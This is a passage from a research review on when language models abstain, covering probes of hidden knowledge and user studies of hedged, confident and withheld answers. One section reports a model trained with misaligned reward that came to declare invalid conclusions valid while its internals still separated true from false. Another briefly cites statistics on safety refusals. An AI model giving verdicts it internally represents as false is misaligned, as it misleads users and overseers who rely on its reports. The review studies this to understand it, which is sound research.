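Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found something similar in open models, mainly Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if a model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They acknowledged that a model could guess some facts about an entity it doesn't know, or know an entity but miss the facts they happened to ask about.

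They then looked for directions in the model's internal space that separate known from unknown entities. The best directions did this for all four types of entity. One was active for "Michael Joordan" but not for "Michael Jordan", and for the nonexistent song "Turquoise Submarine" but not for "Yellow Submarine".

On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the "unknown" direction made the smallest Gemma 2 model decline almost every time. Removing that direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. The removal is more convincing evidence because strengthening the direction required adding a vector about twice as large as the model's normal activations. Both effects were smaller in the larger models.

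Ferrando and colleagues found these directions in the base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Pretraining had apparently taught the model to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and later training linked abstention to that distinction. This may be why a modest amount of fine-tuning can change how often a model abstains without teaching it anything new about what it knows.

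Strengthening the "unknown" direction also interfered with recall. It reduced how much the later parts of the model drew on the entity's name, which they use to retrieve facts about the entity. A model that abstains because of this direction may therefore be failing to retrieve the fact, as well as declining to state it. If so, retesting the model without the option to abstain could underestimate what it has stored.

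A separate search covered only questions that the models had answered. In an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, one component distinguished right answers from wrong ones before the model gave them, with a score of 73%, where 50% is chance. This component tended to respond to text about unknown or undisclosed information. The model's internal state thus contained some information about whether an answer would be wrong, even on questions that the model went on to answer.

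### Facts a model ranks first but never says

Some knowledge stays hidden even when a model tries to answer. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above plausible wrong ones. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every wrong one and calculate the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma was more likely to write the correct answer than the wrong one in only three pairs, because it strongly favoured "BMW". When the researchers asked it whether each candidate was true, it was more likely to reply "True" to the correct answer in five pairs.

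They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly. They say a model has hidden knowledge when an internal score like this one outperforms every score based on the model's output probabilities.

The probe did better for all three models and all four types of fact, by an average of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, mostly because Llama was better at judging candidate answers when asked. For a model like Llama, a developer could recover much of the hidden knowledge by having the model check a list of possible answers, without access to its activations.

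For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Some of these cases could be luck. A random ranking would put the correct answer first about 5% of the time against 20 wrong candidates, but only about 0.5% of the time against 200. Luck is less likely to explain the overall gap, which depends on whole rankings and was statistically significant in all 12 comparisons.

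Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21% to 24%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy would have reached 32%. Lowering the threshold for answering would not make the models give these better answers, because they weren't abstaining. They gave wrong answers even though their activations contained evidence for better ones.

This is stronger evidence of knowledge than the results of a probe that only labels single statements true or false. Such a probe might only detect uncertainty, and knowing that "BMW" is wrong doesn't require knowing the right answer. Still, a probe shows that someone with labelled examples can extract the information, not that the model can use it. Gekhman and colleagues also didn't test related facts. A model that ranks Paris first as the capital of France might not know that Paris is in France, and some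 people would hesitate to say that such a model knows the capital. The models tested had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the size of the gap in today's leading models is uncertain.

### What remains after an honest verdict disappears

Reinforcement learning can change what a model says without removing the relevant distinction inside it. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on a logic task in which the model decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. They gave the model some reward for claiming that the conclusion follows, even without a valid proof. When this reward was large enough relative to the reward for the honest verdict, the model ended up saying that almost every conclusion follows.

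Before this training, they had fitted a linear probe to distinguish conclusions that follow from those that don't. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to ten models that had stopped giving the honest verdict. It still ranked the two kinds of problem correctly 92% to 99% of the time. But with its original cutoff, it classified 55% to 98% of the conclusions that don't follow as ones that do, much as the models did. In models that stayed honest, the probe classified 91% to 99.6% of problems correctly with the same cutoff.

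The difference is like that between discrimination and calibration. Training had shifted the probe's scores but mostly preserved their order, so recovering the truth from a collapsed model would require new labelled examples to reset the cutoff. The probe shows that the information was present when the model gave the wrong verdict, but this doesn't establish that the model used it and chose to say something else.

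These results come from one 3-billion-parameter model on a synthetic task, and the model gave false verdicts rather than abstaining. Bottman and Oblomkov report no such probe for their mathematics model, which abstained on problems it had always solved. They cite 2026 work by Shi and colleagues in which supervised fine-tuning damaged a model's ability to say "I don't know", though probes could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions.

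Che and colleagues found that models which had almost stopped answering easy trivia questions got them right when made to answer. This is still the most direct evidence on abstention itself.

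## How people act on confident, hedged and withheld answers

The pub quiz and drug-dosing example used fixed penalties for a wrong answer and an abstention, but how bad each one is also depends on whether the person relies on the answer, checks it, looks elsewhere or guesses.

### People treat plain answers as confident ones

Zhou and colleagues studied how people act on confident and hedged answers, using a game about obscure capital cities. An imaginary assistant called Marvin answered each question, and the player either relied on the answer or chose to look it up later. In the first version, 25 people saw only the opening words of Marvin's replies, such as "I think it's", so they could judge only the wording. They relied on both emphatic and plain openings nearly 90% of the time, but chose to look up about 90% of the hedged ones. People therefore trust a model's plainly stated guess about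 as much as an answer described as certain.

Three more groups of 25 people then played 50 rounds, with feedback after each one. Marvin's answers were all complete, but half were wrong. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer scored 0, so the error penalty λ was 1. For one group, Marvin was emphatic only when right and hedged only when wrong. For the other two, his wording was misleading on five of the first 20 questions and reliable after that.

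| Marvin's early fault | Good choices in the early rounds | Good choices afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% (all rounds) | 97% (all rounds) |
| Five wrong answers stated emphatically | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers hedged | 66% | 98% |

Zhou and colleagues say that people relied too much on the emphatic answers in the early rounds. This seems a little unfair, because about two thirds of those answers were right, which made relying on them worthwhile at a penalty of 1. Someone who followed Marvin's wording exactly would have chosen well 75% of the time.

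The results from the later rounds are more worrying. Players who had seen confident errors made about four poor choices in the last 30 rounds, while those who had seen needless hedges made fewer than one. That is about 0.7 extra poor choices for each early error, a harm nearly as large as the point a player lost by believing the error. A penalty that counts only the immediate harm may therefore be much too low. But the groups were small, all the participants were in the United States, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying.

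### Hedges on medical questions

Marvin's hedges were useful because they usually marked wrong answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges that were unrelated to whether an answer was right. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. Some saw only answers without hedges, while others saw a hedge at the start of half the answers, chosen at random.

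| What people saw | Final answers correct | Agreed with the system | Intention to use it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 63.9% | 80.9% | 3.25 |
| Half with "I'm not sure, but..." | 72.8% | 74.8% | 2.91 |
| Half with "It's not clear, but..." | 67.9% | 77.6% | 3.36 |
| No AI system | 74.2% | 58.4% | |

The first-person hedge made people more accurate but less inclined to use the system. The impersonal hedge had no clear effect on accuracy or on willingness to use the system. A developer who chose the wording by asking people which system they would use again would therefore reject the first-person hedge, even though it helped people most.

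The hedges seem to have worked by making people warier in general. In the first-person group, people were about as accurate on the answers without a hedge as on those with one. General wariness helps when half of a system's answers are wrong, but if 90% were right, random hedges would probably lead people to distrust correct answers.

The people without the system did at least as well as any other group. They also took less time than those who saw plain answers, about 1.6 minutes per question instead of 2.1. Nearly all of them searched the internet, which few people did when they had plain answers to read. On these questions, a system that abstained every time would probably have left its users no worse off. This result depends on the system being wrong half the time and on a search engine being available.

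### Advice that replaces "I don't know"

Users can also decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also get advice from a language model, chosen because it almost always got these questions wrong.

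In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last three experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The table shows the participants' coverage and selective accuracy, as in earlier sections for the models, calculated from the shares of questions they declined and got right.

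| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Coverage, no AI | Coverage, AI | Selective accuracy, no AI | Selective accuracy, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 83% | 99% | 34% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 79% | 98% | 42% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 68% | 98% | 41% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 59% | 92% | 46% | 17% |
| 4 | No | 65% | 99% | 42% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 61% | 93% | 44% | 15% |

As well as filling gaps in people's knowledge, the wrong advice must have led many to give up a right answer. Without payment, people with the AI got 9.2% of all the questions right, compared with 27.5% for those without it. People with the AI were also more confident, averaging 76 out of 100 compared with 30.

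Payment led people to ask for advice less often and get more questions right, but they still declined far fewer questions than people without the AI. In the fourth experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, and the results were similar.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was wrong, following it can't have been sensible delegation. But the participants didn't know it was wrong. Someone who has found chatbots usually right about films has good reason to follow one, and the newer models the researchers checked did get most of these questions right. The experiments show how much harm a confident error can do, but not that people trust AI too much on average. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

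The paid version of the third experiment also allows a rough estimate of the best threshold for the model. People without advice scored −5 points per 100 questions, and people with wrong advice scored −60. Suppose that an abstention leaves people where they would be without the AI, and that right advice would earn them at most 100 points. The threshold formula for reward models then gives

(−5 + 60) / (100 + 60) = 0.34

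The model should therefore answer only if it is at least 34% likely to be right, and this threshold is higher if people sometimes ignore good advice. The payments alone imply a threshold of 50%. The estimate is lower partly because people who get no answer often guess, and guess badly. With a penalty of 9 and the same behaviour, the threshold would be 53%, compared with 90% from the payments alone, although people would surely guess less if errors were penalised that heavily.

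### Satisfaction with abstention

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had people rate abstentions alongside right and wrong answers to the same questions. The reward model experiments described earlier didn't make this comparison. Each of the 599 participants saw 18 questions, mostly about everyday facts. The replies were a mixture of correct answers, invented ones and, for most participants, two or four abstentions. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

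Participants' satisfaction averaged about 3.8 for correct answers, about 3.0 for wrong ones and only 1.2 for an unexplained "I'm unable to answer that question". They preferred wrong answers to this refusal even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Putting these satisfaction ratings into the threshold formula gives a threshold far below zero, so a model trained to maximise this kind of satisfaction would always answer. This is a more direct reason for concern about human feedback than annotators' mild dislike of hedged text.

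Explanations helped when abstentions were rare. When the system explained that it had found too little information, or conflicting information, satisfaction with its abstentions rose from 1.2 to 1.9 among people who saw two of them. Among people who saw four, the rise was small and could have been due to chance.

However, people's average ratings of the system's competence, trustworthiness and usefulness were about the same whether it never abstained or abstained on 22% of the questions. The exception was people with a strong dislike of uncertainty, who preferred the system that always answered. They were also worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Abstaining did not lead people to rate the system's other answers as more accurate.

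These ratings came from people who hadn't chosen the questions, had nothing at stake and never acted on the answers. Users with a real need may react more strongly in either direction. In *Learning from AVA* (2026), which describes an assistant for policy research, one user called "I don't know" half of the answer they were looking for. Another said that if the assistant kept responding that way, "I'm just going to go and use Google." Switching to Google may be the best outcome for the user, though it is a loss for the developer.

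Evidence on whether people leave when a model withholds an answer comes mostly from safety refusals. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the randomness in language models' replies as a natural experiment. The same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so users who were refused can be compared with users who got an answer. In seven of 13 comparisons, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Kireyev also cites a 2025 study by Pasch of votes in Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' replies. Replies that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary replies.

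We probably can't learn much from these figures about how people react when a model admits it doesn't know. Refusing a request as harmful may make someone feel judged in a way that "I don't know" may not. Whether people send another message isn't a good measure of satisfaction either, because in one group of conversations, 78% of the messages people wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the original request.

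### How abstaining affects later advice

Abstaining can also change how people treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked 455 people to make eight financial decisions with AI advice that was always sound. For one group, the system gave no advice on two randomly chosen decisions. They then compared how often people in the groups changed their choice to follow the advice on the last two decisions.

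Among people who rated themselves as financially skilled, acceptance of advice was 38% with the system that always gave it and 53% with the system that sometimes abstained. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73% to 68%, a drop small enough to be chance. The effect depended on how skilled people thought they were, not on how accurate they were. Those who rated themselves as skilled accepted advice about equally often under both systems at first, but the ones who got advice on every decision followed it less and less.

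Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the self-rated experts finding it less mentally demanding to weigh up advice when the system sometimes abstained. But they estimate that the lower effort explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. The comparison also favoured abstention in one respect, because where one system abstained, the other recommended switching, even if the person's first choice was just as good. Such advice could annoy a confident person, though the researchers found no sign that people who met more disagreement became less receptive.

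If the result holds for professionals, a higher threshold for answering could keep doctors and lawyers willing to listen when the model does answer, a benefit that the scoring rule leaves out. However, only 115 participants counted as experts, and they rated their own expertise.

### Trials with doctors

Trials in medicine show that training and experience don't fully protect people from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested doctors who were free to ignore the AI. According to NEJM Clinician, the trial gave six fictitious cases and optional advice from GPT-4o to 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. About 70% consulted the model, and those whose advice contained deliberate, clinically important errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those with error-free advice.

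The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a larger effect in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. That 30% error rate is high for a medical product, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their ratings.

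People seem to be warier of AI on medical questions than on some other tasks. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about errors made people less comfortable relying on a language model instead of ordinary search for medical questions, but people still preferred the model for emotional companionship. The effect on medical questions was fairly small, and the study did not measure whether people checked the answers.

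The best-known example in law is anecdotal. In 2023 a lawyer filed a brief containing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. If ChatGPT's answer had been that it could not provide a suitable precedent, the lawyer would have had to spend some time on research.

The two experiments with doctors compared wrong advice with right advice. Setting a threshold for answering would also require a group of doctors whose system abstains on the same cases, to show whether they then reach the diagnosis themselves, order another test or guess.
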